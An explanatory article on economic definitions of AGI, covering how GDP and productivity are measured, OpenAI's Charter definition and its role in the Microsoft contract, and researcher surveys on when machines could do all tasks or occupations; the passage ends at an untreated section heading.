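# Economic definitions of AGI and the argument that real AGI would show up in GDP growth

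## What is being defined and what is being measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contested term for AI with broad, roughly human-level or higher ability. An economic definition defines AGI by the work a system can do or does, rather than by how it thinks, so claims about AGI can be compared with economic statistics. In 2026 that comparison was puzzling. On September 3, Greg Brockman, president of the AI company OpenAI, closed a press briefing on a new model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era," as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. In the same quarter, output per hour of work in US business was only 2.1% higher than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics release *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

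Some people take slow growth as a sign that AGI has not arrived. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed in 2025 that the real sign of AGI would be economic growth of about 10% a year. Whether 2% growth is compatible with an "AGI era" depends on what growth statistics measure and what "AGI" means, and the statistics are easier to define.

### Output, prices and productivity

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US figures, defines gross domestic product (GDP) in its handbook chapter *Fundamental Concepts* (2019) as the market value of the goods, services and structures that an economy produces in a given period. The total leaves out unpaid work at home, such as housework, do-it-yourself projects and the care of family members. For example, preparing a household's tax return adds to GDP only if the household pays an accountant to do it. Most government services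 have no market price, so BEA values them at what they cost to produce.

An imaginary island that makes only bread can illustrate how the main measures fit together. In the first year, its mill grows grain and sells $200,000 of flour to its bakery, which sells 100,000 loaves at $5 each. GDP is $500,000, the value of the bread. Adding the flour would count it twice, because the price of each loaf already covers it. GDP also equals the sum of each business's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other businesses. The mill's value added is $200,000 and the bakery's is $300,000. In the second year, the islanders work slightly longer, install two more machines and bake 4% more bread, and the price of a loaf rises by 3%.

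| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaves | 100,000 | 104,000 | +4% |
| Price of a loaf | $5.00 | $5.15 | +3% |
| Nominal GDP | $500,000 | $535,600 | +7.1% |
| Real GDP, in year 1 prices | $500,000 | $520,000 | +4% |
| Hours worked | 10,000 | 10,100 | +1% |
| Machines | 50 | 52 | +4% |
| Labor productivity, real output per hour | $50.00 | $51.49 | +3% |
| Total factor productivity | | | +1.8% |

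Nominal GDP uses current prices, so it grew by 7.1% even though the island had only 4% more bread. Real GDP growth removes the change in prices. BEA explains that when a news report gives a single growth percentage, it is normally the real rate. Nadella's 10% also makes sense only as a real rate, because inflation alone could push nominal growth that high.

Labor productivity is real output divided by hours worked. It rose by 3% on the island, but part of that rise came from the extra machines, which gave each worker more equipment to use. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that neither more labor nor more capital explains. BLS's *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the agency's handbook of methods, gives the calculation, which goes back to the economist Robert Solow:

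growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (labor's share × growth in labor) − (capital's share × growth in capital)

The shares are the portions of income that go to workers and to the owners of capital. If the islanders' wages make up 60% of income and the return on machines 40%, total factor productivity growth is 4 − (0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 4), or 1.8%. The 3% rise in labor productivity splits into 1.8 points from total factor productivity and 1.2 points from the growth of machines per hour worked. Calculations with real data also include a term for changes in the skill and experience of the workforce.

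Economists also call total factor productivity the residual, because it is what remains after a subtraction. It is a rough guide to technology, since it also includes the effects of better management and economies of scale. The formula assumes that markets are perfectly competitive, so that an input's earnings reflect what it adds to output, and that doubling all inputs would double output. New technology can also raise output without raising the residual. BLS counts software as capital, so part of AI's contribution may appear as capital growth.

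Labor productivity and total factor productivity can change by very different amounts when a machine takes over work. BLS's *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* compares a firm in which ten people dig a mile of trench a day by hand with a rival that digs the same mile with two people and an excavator. Labor productivity is five times as high at the rival, but the excavator costs as much as eight employees, so total factor productivity is the same at both firms. An AI system that did the work of eight clerks and cost as much as they did would likewise sharply raise labor productivity without raising total factor productivity.

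Output per hour can also rise without GDP rising, because real GDP growth is roughly the growth of hours worked plus the growth of output per hour. If the islanders baked the same 100,000 loaves in half the time and took the rest of the day off, labor productivity would double but GDP would not grow. An AI system that replaced workers who then found nothing else to do would have the same effect. A sharp rise in output per hour is therefore weaker evidence for a claim like Nadella's than a sharp rise in GDP would be.

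The usual US productivity figure also covers only the nonfarm business sector, which was about 76% of GDP in 2023. BLS excludes general government, private households and the nonprofit institutions that serve them, because statisticians estimate the output of these sectors mainly from what their workers earn. Output estimated this way moves with pay, so it shows little or no productivity growth even if the workers achieve more.

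### What growth rates mean over time

Because growth compounds, the difference between 2% and 10% annual growth is much larger than it looks. An economy's doubling time in years is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 1 plus the growth rate, or roughly 70 divided by the rate in percent. An economy growing at 2% doubles in about 35 years, and one growing at 10% doubles in about seven. After a decade, the slower economy is 22% larger than at the start, and the faster one is about two and a half times its original size. After 35 years, the slower economy has doubled and the faster one has grown about 28-fold.

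In December 2024, BLS calculated that US labor productivity had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since 1947, so the figure for the third quarter of 2026 was ordinary. An economy that sped up from 2% annual growth to 3% would double in 23 years instead of 35, and after 35 years it would be about 40% larger than if it had stayed at 2%. A technology that caused this increase would have a substantial effect and still fall far short of Nadella's 10% mark.

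A single headline number can also make growth look larger than it was. US agencies usually state quarterly growth at an annual rate, as if the quarter's pace continued for a full year. If output rose by 2.4% in one quarter, the reported growth rate would be about 10%, even though the economy had grown by only 2.4%. The doubling times above apply only if growth continues at the same rate.

### Capability, adoption and effect

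Suppose a company builds an AI accountant. In a year-long trial it keeps the books of several firms, makes fewer mistakes than their staff and costs less. The trial shows its capability, meaning what the system could do. Adoption is how widely people use it. Most firms hesitate, and those that use it account for only 2% of all accounting work. Effect is what that use changes in the economy. If accounting takes up 1% of all hours worked in business, and the system saves half of the accounting hours at the firms that use it, the total saving is 0.01% of hours. BLS publishes productivity growth to one decimal place, so this saving would not show up in the published figure.

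Full adoption would change the figures, but less than the trial might suggest. If every firm handed all its accounting to the AI, output per hour would rise once, by about 1%. GDP would rise by a similar amount only if the former accountants found other work of about the same value. Wide adoption could also have no measurable effect, for example if firms kept all their accountants to check the AI's work. A less capable system could have a larger effect if it were more widely used. Simple invoicing software, for example, could save more hours than the AI accountant does if every firm in the country used it.

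Brockman's remark and the productivity figure differ in much the same way as the trial and the statistics in this example. Fried mentions that OpenAI lists filling out a draft tax return from a wage statement among the abilities of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. This is evidence of capability, but it is incomplete, since Fried adds that it remains to be seen how well the model does such work in practice without critical errors. The productivity figure, output per hour, measures effect. An advanced model and 2% growth contradict each other only if one also assumes that this kind of capability leads quickly to wide use, and wide use to much faster growth.

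The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the same distinction, between technical capability, operational deployment and societal transformation. It attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences in which of the three forecasters have in mind. It also finds that people who share a definition and look at the same data still disagree substantially, so clearer terms would settle only part of the dispute.

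Economic definitions of AGI differ mainly in which of the three they refer to. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," and *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) connected the launch of Astra to that wording. Read plainly, the Charter definition concerns capability, so the AI accountant would count toward it on the day it passed its trial, even with no customers. Other definitions require a drop-in remote worker, an AI system that can take over a remote employee's job without the employer redesigning the work. This is still a capability, but one that includes being easy to adopt. Nadella's 10% benchmark refers only to effect, so a boom with some other cause would meet it, but a faultless AI accountant would not if nobody hired it.

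Capability and adoption are harder to separate in practice than in the example. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by what each counts as an achievement, and notes that it is hard to settle whether a system could feasibly do a job until someone deploys it. A trial may leave out clients who lose their receipts or tax inspectors who call with questions. Adoption is therefore also evidence about capability. If the AI accountant stayed cheap and available for ten years and hardly anyone hired it, that would be some reason to doubt the trial.

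Small differences in wording can move the expected date of AGI by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. Sarma and colleagues take the later milestone to require deployment as well as capability. But the 69 years between the dates are not a good estimate of how long adoption takes, because some of the gap probably comes from how people respond to the question. Different phrasings of the same definition shifted the answers by 10 to 15 years, and a machine that can do every task can presumably also do every job.

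Other definitions are based on cognitive abilities or learning efficiency rather than economic effects. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for it with tasks adapted from human intelligence tests in ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and visual processing. It states that its score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) observes that a system could meet a cognitive standard and still be economically useless because it was too expensive to run or had the wrong abilities for current markets, while a narrow system for drug discovery could have a huge economic impact without being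 anywhere near AGI. Aguilera Briones criticizes economic definitions because economic value is not a cognitive property. A firm may replace a worker with a machine for reasons of cost or scale, not because the machine matches human thought. On the same account, the best defense of the economic approach is that the consequences for work are what society cares about.

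## OpenAI's definition and the contract that used it

OpenAI defined AGI in its Charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018. The definition appears in a sentence about the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI also promised in the Charter that if a project that shared its values and its concern for safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In 2019 AGI also became a condition in OpenAI's commercial agreement with Microsoft, and remained one for almost seven years. Both the promise and the agreement required somebody to decide whether a system was AGI, and the definition leaves much of that decision open.

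### The wording, phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" does not specify how much autonomy is required. A program that drafts a contract on request and then waits for the next instruction has some autonomy, and a program that handles a client's legal affairs for a year has far more. Aguilera Briones observes that the Charter names autonomy without stating any condition that an outside judge could check. Franzen reports that OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026, as able to work across spreadsheets, websites and desktop programs and finish jobs with many steps, but that OpenAI researcher Mia Glaese expects humans to go on directing the work "at a much higher level." Human employees also take direction, so the phrase must allow some supervision, but the Charter does not specify how much.

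The next word, "systems," is plural, so a literal reading would count a collection of specialized programs as AGI. A thousand such programs, each better than people at a single job, could together outperform humans at most work even if none of them could learn a second job.

"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer tasks, and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while the company's previous model scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. Astra was better and faster, so the two models are easy to rank. A comparison with people can easily give mixed results. A system might make fewer errors than an accountant but cost three times as much, or finish in a minute but make more errors.

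It also matters which humans the system has to outperform. Most adults cannot draft a patent application, so outperforming the average adult at it is much easier than outperforming a patent attorney. The standard could also rise with the technology. If patent attorneys use the AI system themselves, it outperforms them only when their contribution doesn't improve the result. Restatements of the definition set different standards. Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI's standard as doing the tasks as well as a human or better, so matching humans is enough. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, requires expert-level work, including complex projects that last for months.

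The Charter does not exclude physical labor from "work," so on a plain reading nursing, cooking and construction all count. Software without a body could therefore fail the test even if it outperformed every office worker. Later versions usually narrow the scope. Fortune's paraphrase covers only cognitive tasks, and METR's definition covers only non-physical work. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) likewise uses "economically useful cognitive work." The term AGI is older than this narrower scope. METR quotes Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, which required AGI to be usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence.

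The word "most" in OpenAI's definition could mean most tasks, most hours or most wages. An imaginary town shows how much depends on this choice. It has 100 different work tasks, and an available AI system does some of them.

| Kind of work | Tasks | Hours a week | Hourly wage | Weekly wages | The AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine desk work | 35 | 250 | $30 | $7,500 | Better and cheaper than people |
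| Expert desk work | 25 | 150 | $90 | $13,500 | Better than people, but costs more |
| Physical work | 40 | 600 | $25 | $15,000 | Cannot do it |

The next table gives the share of the town's work at which the system outperforms people, under different readings of the definition.

| Reading | Share of tasks | Share of hours | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work counts, and only quality matters | 60% | 40% | 58% |
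| All work counts, and the system must also be cheaper | 35% | 25% | 21% |
| Only desk work counts, and only quality matters | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only desk work counts, and the system must also be cheaper | 58% | 63% | 36% |

If "most" means more than half, the same system is AGI on seven of the twelve readings. Forecasters sometimes set the bar at 90% of occupations, which the system meets only if the judge ignores both physical work and cost. Autonomy could also change the result. If a person has to check all of the expert work, and the judge decides that such checking rules out high autonomy, the expert work does not count, even on readings that ignore cost.

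On every reading of the definition, a program that can only play chess fails, and a cheap robot that did everything better than everyone would pass. The disputes concern systems in between, such as Astra, which is strong at desk work but has no body.

### The moving basket

The phrase "economically valuable" raises a different problem, because the value of work changes once a machine can do it. Suppose all the work in an economy consists of tasks A, such as bookkeeping and drafting documents, worth 60, and tasks B, such as nursing and building, worth 40. An AI system learns to do all of A better than people. At current prices, it outperforms humans at 60% of economically valuable work, so it meets the definition.

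The system is also cheap to run, and competition pushes the price of A down by 95%. People buy the same quantity as before. Tasks A are now worth 3 and tasks B are still worth 40, so the AI system outperforms humans at 3/43 of economically valuable work, or about 7%. The system no longer meets the definition, even though it has lost none of its abilities and the economy gets the same output at a lower price.

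A much smaller fall in price would have been enough. If the price of A falls by a fraction *d* and the quantity stays the same, A's share of the total value is

60(1 − *d*) / (60(1 − *d*) + 40)

This share drops below one half when *d* exceeds one third. The result depends on how much more people buy when the price falls. If they bought 20 times as much of A at a twentieth of the price, A would still be worth 60. To keep A above half of the total after a 95% price cut, the quantity would have to rise more than 13-fold. That is imaginable for software but unlikely for tax returns, because most people need only one a year. Measuring work by hours or wages instead of prices makes the problem worse, because once nobody is paid to do A, its share of paid hours and wages is zero.

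An obvious solution is to hold the list of tasks and their values constant from a base year, much as real GDP removes price changes. At the old prices, the AI system still does 60% of valuable work, however cheap that work becomes. Some forecasters already do something like this. Aguilera Briones mentions a threshold based on the share of 2025 occupations that AI could automate, regardless of what jobs people do later.

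But a frozen basket grows out of date. An extreme case is a basket from 1800, when most workers in the United States worked on farms. Tractors, combine harvesters and milking machines now plow, reap, thresh and milk faster and more cheaply than people with hand tools. Suppose that farm work made up three quarters of the value of all work in 1800, and that machines now outperform people at four fifths of it. Machines would then outperform people at 60% of the economically valuable work of 1800, without counting the machines that spin and weave.

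Farm machinery would therefore satisfy "outperform" and "most," so only "highly autonomous" could exclude it. That phrase rules out a tractor with a driver, but it less clearly rules out a driverless tractor and a milking robot. Hardly anyone would call a well-equipped modern farm AGI. With an old enough base year, the definition measures how much work machines have taken over since then, and narrow machines can take over a great deal of it. People meanwhile moved into jobs that did not exist in 1800, so a society can automate most of an old basket of work and still have nearly everyone employed.

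One could instead value each task at what it would cost to have people do it now. Bookkeeping would then keep its high value even after the AI system made it cheap. This rule fails when machines do far more of a task than people ever would. A processor that performs a billion additions a second does the work of ten billion clerks who each take ten seconds per sum, more than there are people on Earth. At clerks' wages, its additions would be worth more than everything else in the economy, and an ordinary computer would count as AGI.

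Choosing a base year shortly before the system appeared avoids most of these absurdities, particularly if a single system must be able to do the varied work in the basket. The Charter includes neither condition. A judge could add them, but would then be writing part of the definition.

### What the definition measures

Aguilera Briones, writing in June 2026, proposes a framework for assessing whether a definition of AGI could settle a public dispute. It rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

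- whether competent people could turn it into a test and agree on the outcome
- whether it requires breadth across different domains
- whether it states clearly what role autonomy plays
- whether it specifies the standard of comparison, such as which humans
- whether the same rule would give comparable results over time

The Charter definition rates "partial" on all five criteria. Its standard, the human worker, is concrete, but it leaves open the occupations, quality, supervision, cost and time. On stability, Aguilera Briones notes that the definition has no rule for how the list of occupations should change as the economy does, which is the general form of the moving-basket problem. The cognitive definition of Hendrycks, Song and colleagues rates high on the test, the breadth and the standard of comparison. A looser definition, that AGI is whatever beats people at most cognitive tasks,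 rates low on everything except testability.

Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, devised the criteria and assigned every rating, and acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other raters would agree. The framework is more useful as a list of what the Charter doesn't specify than as a ranking.

A separate part of the framework covers who controls a definition. OpenAI wrote the Charter definition and can revise it through an undisclosed procedure. The definition names nobody to certify that a system meets it and includes no way to appeal. Aguilera Briones also points out that OpenAI has interests on both sides, since saying AGI has arrived can help a company raise money and saying it is still far off can help the company avoid regulation. These interests are a reason to want someone other than OpenAI to apply the definition, though they don't make it wrong.

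The main defense of the economic approach is that it measures what society cares about. That suits the Charter, which is about how AGI will affect humanity. But the defense is weakened because the Charter's definition covers only capability. People who care about what happens to work would also need to know how widely AGI is adopted and what effect it has.

The main objection to the Charter definition is that economic value is not a cognitive property. Aguilera Briones points out that a machine could displace workers only because it is cheap, and that a system could match human thinking in a field with no labor market. Research mathematics, for instance, employs so few people that complete mastery of it would add almost nothing to a share measured in hours or wages. The objection is strong when the definition is presented as a measure of intelligence, as the name AGI suggests, but weak when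 it is used to forecast effects on employment, a purpose for which Aguilera Briones accepts it.

### AGI as a contract term

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave the definition a legal use. The programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) that OpenAI announced in July 2019 that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies," with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights would therefore end at AGI.

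At first, OpenAI alone decided when it had reached AGI. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion from 2019 on, but OpenAI could in principle end Microsoft's rights by announcing that a system had passed a vaguely worded test. According to Fortune, Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI considered doing so because of an AI coding agent. Such an agent would have been a poor fit for the Charter definition, because software development is only a small part of all paid work.

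A more concrete test became public in December 2024, when The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the report, under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's summary of the report describes the profit figure as an addition to wording much like the Charter's. If so, a system would have had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also be able to generate those profits.

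A sum of money is easier to check than a share of all work, although "able to generate" is still open to dispute because it requires a forecast as well as an audit. The larger problem is that profit depends on much besides what a system can do. If two companies had equally capable systems and competed on price, their customers would receive most of the benefit and neither company might ever earn $100 billion. The 95% price cut in the moving-basket example would have the same result. But a company with a popular, limited chatbot and no serious rivals could pass the profit test without coming near the Charter's standard. The threshold made more sense as protection for investors. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The condition would therefore probably have kept Microsoft's rights in place for years.

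The companies changed the procedure in October 2025. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still be the one to declare AGI, but that an independent panel of experts would then verify the declaration. Several terms depended on the result:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive place of Microsoft's cloud service Azure in offering OpenAI's models to software developers, would last until AGI.
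- OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models no longer depended on AGI, because its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. But a verdict that AGI had been reached would still affect OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which came to 20% of OpenAI's revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI stood to gain from such a verdict and Microsoft from a delay, although Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI and would have shared in any rise in its value.

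An independent panel was an improvement on letting OpenAI decide alone, but the announcement did not name the panel's members or describe the test they would apply. It also gave the panel no role until OpenAI declared AGI, so the panel could have rejected a premature claim but could not have acted if OpenAI had reached AGI without declaring it. Elsewhere, the agreement used a measurable standard. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before any declaration, its models would be subject to limits stated in computing power.

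On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later they removed the definition's main consequences. Under the amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive.

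OpenAI's announcement does not mention AGI. Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. That is the natural reading, since the payments that once depended on the panel now depend on dates and a cap. Aguilera Briones cautions that the companies have not explained why they made the change or said whether the panel still has any function.

### "Mission concept or spiritual concept"

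OpenAI was also giving AGI less emphasis in its public statements. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and in April 2026 he published new company principles. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles focus less than the Charter on AGI as a distant goal and more on the present, including the concentration of power in a few companies and a promise of "universal prosperity." OpenAI kept the Charter and its definition of AGI.

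Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" at the launch of Astra on September 3, but he was more guarded in the rest of the briefing. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, quotes a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and thought it "not unreasonable" to feel that the era had begun. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept." He left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, but said he thought it did.

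Accounts of the briefing disagree on the definition of AGI. Franzen measured the announcement against the Charter's definition. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which does not mention work. Astra might meet one of these definitions and fail the other.

Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, which OpenAI can use without consequence. The newsletter Tech Trenches points out that the welcome to the AGI era came 129 days after the contract was amended, but accepts that this order of events does not reveal anyone's motive. Both Tech Trenches and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* note that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks.

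The timing affects how much weight to give Brockman's opinion. Between October 2025 and April 2026, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to a panel of experts, and Microsoft would have had good reason to contest it. When Brockman made his remark in September 2026, it had no contractual effect, and nobody had to show that Astra met the Charter's definition. He may still be right about Astra, but his statement is evidence of what he believes and adds little to the evidence about how much of the world's work the model can do better than people.

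### Could anyone rule on it?

OpenAI never made a formal declaration under the contract, so the panel never had a case to decide. The history of the clause therefore does not prove that a neutral judge could not apply the Charter definition and reach a defensible verdict. Courts regularly apply vague standards such as "reasonable care." They can do this because a judge has the authority to decide and earlier cases narrow the range of possible answers. A panel on AGI could have worked in a similar way if the companies had told it which work to count, which year's prices to use, and which people the system had to beat.

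The episode suggests that those instructions are hard to write, or at least unattractive. Two large companies had a lot of money at stake in the definition and ample opportunity to make it precise, but they never publicly spelled out what "most economically valuable work" included. They reportedly added a profit figure, then appointed outside experts, and finally switched to dates and a cap, which an accountant can check without judging whether anything is AGI. The companies may have had other reasons for the last step, since OpenAI also gained the freedom to sell all its products through other cloud providers.

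OpenAI's Charter still promises to assist a rival project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, so whether the promise applies depends on how AGI is defined. If Brockman is right about Astra, that can no longer happen and the promise has lapsed. Otherwise, OpenAI could still have to stop competing with another company, with the details left to "case-by-case agreements."

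## Definitions based on replacing workers

Whoever applies the Charter definition has to decide which work counts and how to value it. Other definitions are based on whether a candidate can do a job, which employers judge all the time. These definitions differ in whether they count tasks, jobs or occupations. A task is one piece of work, such as reconciling a bank statement. A job is the bundle of tasks that one person does for one employer, and an occupation is a category of similar jobs, such as accountant. The definitions also differ in whether physical work matters, and in whether a machine only has to be able to do the work or an employer has to choose it.

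### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an alternative to the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it cannot tell it from a human. To pass his "employment test," AI programs would have to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Nilsson's proposal, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, measures progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of these jobs that machines can perform acceptably.

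"Acceptably" is a lower standard than the Charter's "outperform." The test covers physical jobs as well as office work, and Foresight Institute treats the "Wozniak test," in which a machine has to make coffee in a randomly chosen home, as a special case. The test measures what machines can do, so the fraction can rise without anyone losing a job. On a strict reading, a program that did nine tenths of every job would score zero, because the test counts only whole jobs.

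In 2014, the researchers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom similarly defined "high-level machine intelligence" as an AI system that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, later replaced "most" with 95% of the occupations on the US government's list. Surveys of AI researchers have since defined "high-level machine intelligence" much more strictly.

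### Every task or every occupation

The dates 2047 and 2116 come from a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and gave randomly chosen groups different questions that were meant to be nearly the same.

- 1,714 people estimated when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers."
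- 774 people estimated when the "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both versions included instructions to ignore aspects of work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption." The later date therefore does not require deployment, although Sarma and colleagues read it as if it did.

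The same two questions appeared in surveys in 2016 and 2022, and the gap between the answers was large every time.

| Survey | Participants | Even odds of machines beating people at every task | Even odds of machines beating people in every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

According to *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, an essay by a former employee of the organization that ran the surveys, Katja Grace intended "task" broadly enough that any occupation would count as one complicated task. Machines would then master every occupation by the time they mastered every task, but the respondents estimated that the occupations would take about 70 years longer.

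The gap also appears in the raw responses, so it does not come from how the researchers averaged the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that among people asked for the number of years until a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for all tasks and 70 years for all occupations.

The exact year 2116 is much less reliable. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates no more than 50 years ahead, so their contribution to any later date is an extrapolation. Adamczewski also found that opinion on the occupations was polarized, with many respondents giving a probability near zero for 2080 and 2100 and many others giving one near 100%. The year 2116 falls between these two groups and is not a date most researchers had in mind.

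Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Respondents may have ignored the instruction and thought about adoption when they read "full automation of labor." Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in a preprint of the same paper, consider this plausible based on their experience testing the questions. If so, the surveyed researchers expect employers to keep hiring people for decades to do work that machines could do better and more cheaply.

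The preprint also suggests that respondents may have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks. Other survey answers count against this. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. If physical work were the main obstacle, one would expect more answers like plumbing and fewer like programming. But the respondents were computer scientists, who may see the difficulties of their own work more easily than those of other jobs.

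A third difference is that only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so respondents who feared a war or a collapse might have given later dates for occupations. In the essay, the former employee doubts that most people read the wording so closely.

According to the essay, the most likely explanation is that people understood a "task" as something narrow and well specified. The earlier questions may have encouraged this. People in the tasks group had first considered four items from a list of 39, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, and the survey's combined forecast put most of the list within ten years. People in the occupations group had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then tried to think of an even harder case. This explanation fits the evidence best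 because it doesn't assume that respondents read the questions carefully or disobeyed the instructions. If it is right, the 2047 date may refer to machines that are excellent at defined assignments but cannot yet handle a job with vague and shifting responsibilities.

Adamczewski combines the two questions into a single forecast, with a median of 2073. He also finds that other writers report the task date, 2047, far more often than the later occupation date, although the disagreement between the two is unresolved.

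Newer surveys use different definitions or poll different people, and both affect the forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel polled in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. For superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, the median date was 2047. This matches the 2023 survey only by coincidence, since the newer definition leaves out physical work and allows a much higher cost.

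A different group of respondents gave a date 17 years earlier for the same definition, the original wording about tasks. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which describes the group as largely junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community.

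### The drop-in remote worker

The drop-in remote worker is a less demanding standard than the surveys' requirement that AI do all human work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, helped popularize the idea in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He described an AI agent that joins a company and is onboarded like a new employee. It exchanges messages with colleagues, attends video calls, uses the company's software and works alone for weeks on a large project.

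Aschenbrenner expected AGI by 2027 and described it as AI that could automate essentially all cognitive jobs, or "all jobs that could be done remotely." A few lines later he gave a standard that is much narrower, because it covers only one small occupation: a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He cared about this occupation because he expected automated researchers to solve the remaining problems quickly.

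"Drop-in" adds a condition that the survey definitions lack, which is that companies should have to adapt very little to use the AI. Aschenbrenner argued that to profit from weaker models, companies have to change their procedures and build new infrastructure. He thought that drop-in workers might arrive before companies had finished adapting to the weaker models, in which case the economic value of AI would rise suddenly. The definition still concerns what AI could do, not how widely it is used, and he accepted that regulation and social choices could slow its use in medicine and law, and that robotics might take longer.

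Later writers have applied the idea more loosely. Miessler's *I Think AGI Just Happened* argues that AGI arrived when Anthropic connected its Claude model to the messaging service Slack, and illustrates this with an imaginary office coordinator who struggles with reports and technical work. Aschenbrenner's description includes access to the company's chat, but it also includes weeks of independent work in every job that people can do remotely, which is a far higher standard.

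*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) offers a more precise test for one occupation. It defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human engineers than the AI. The test concerns the company's preference, so an AI can meet it even if the company fires no one.

### How much work is remote

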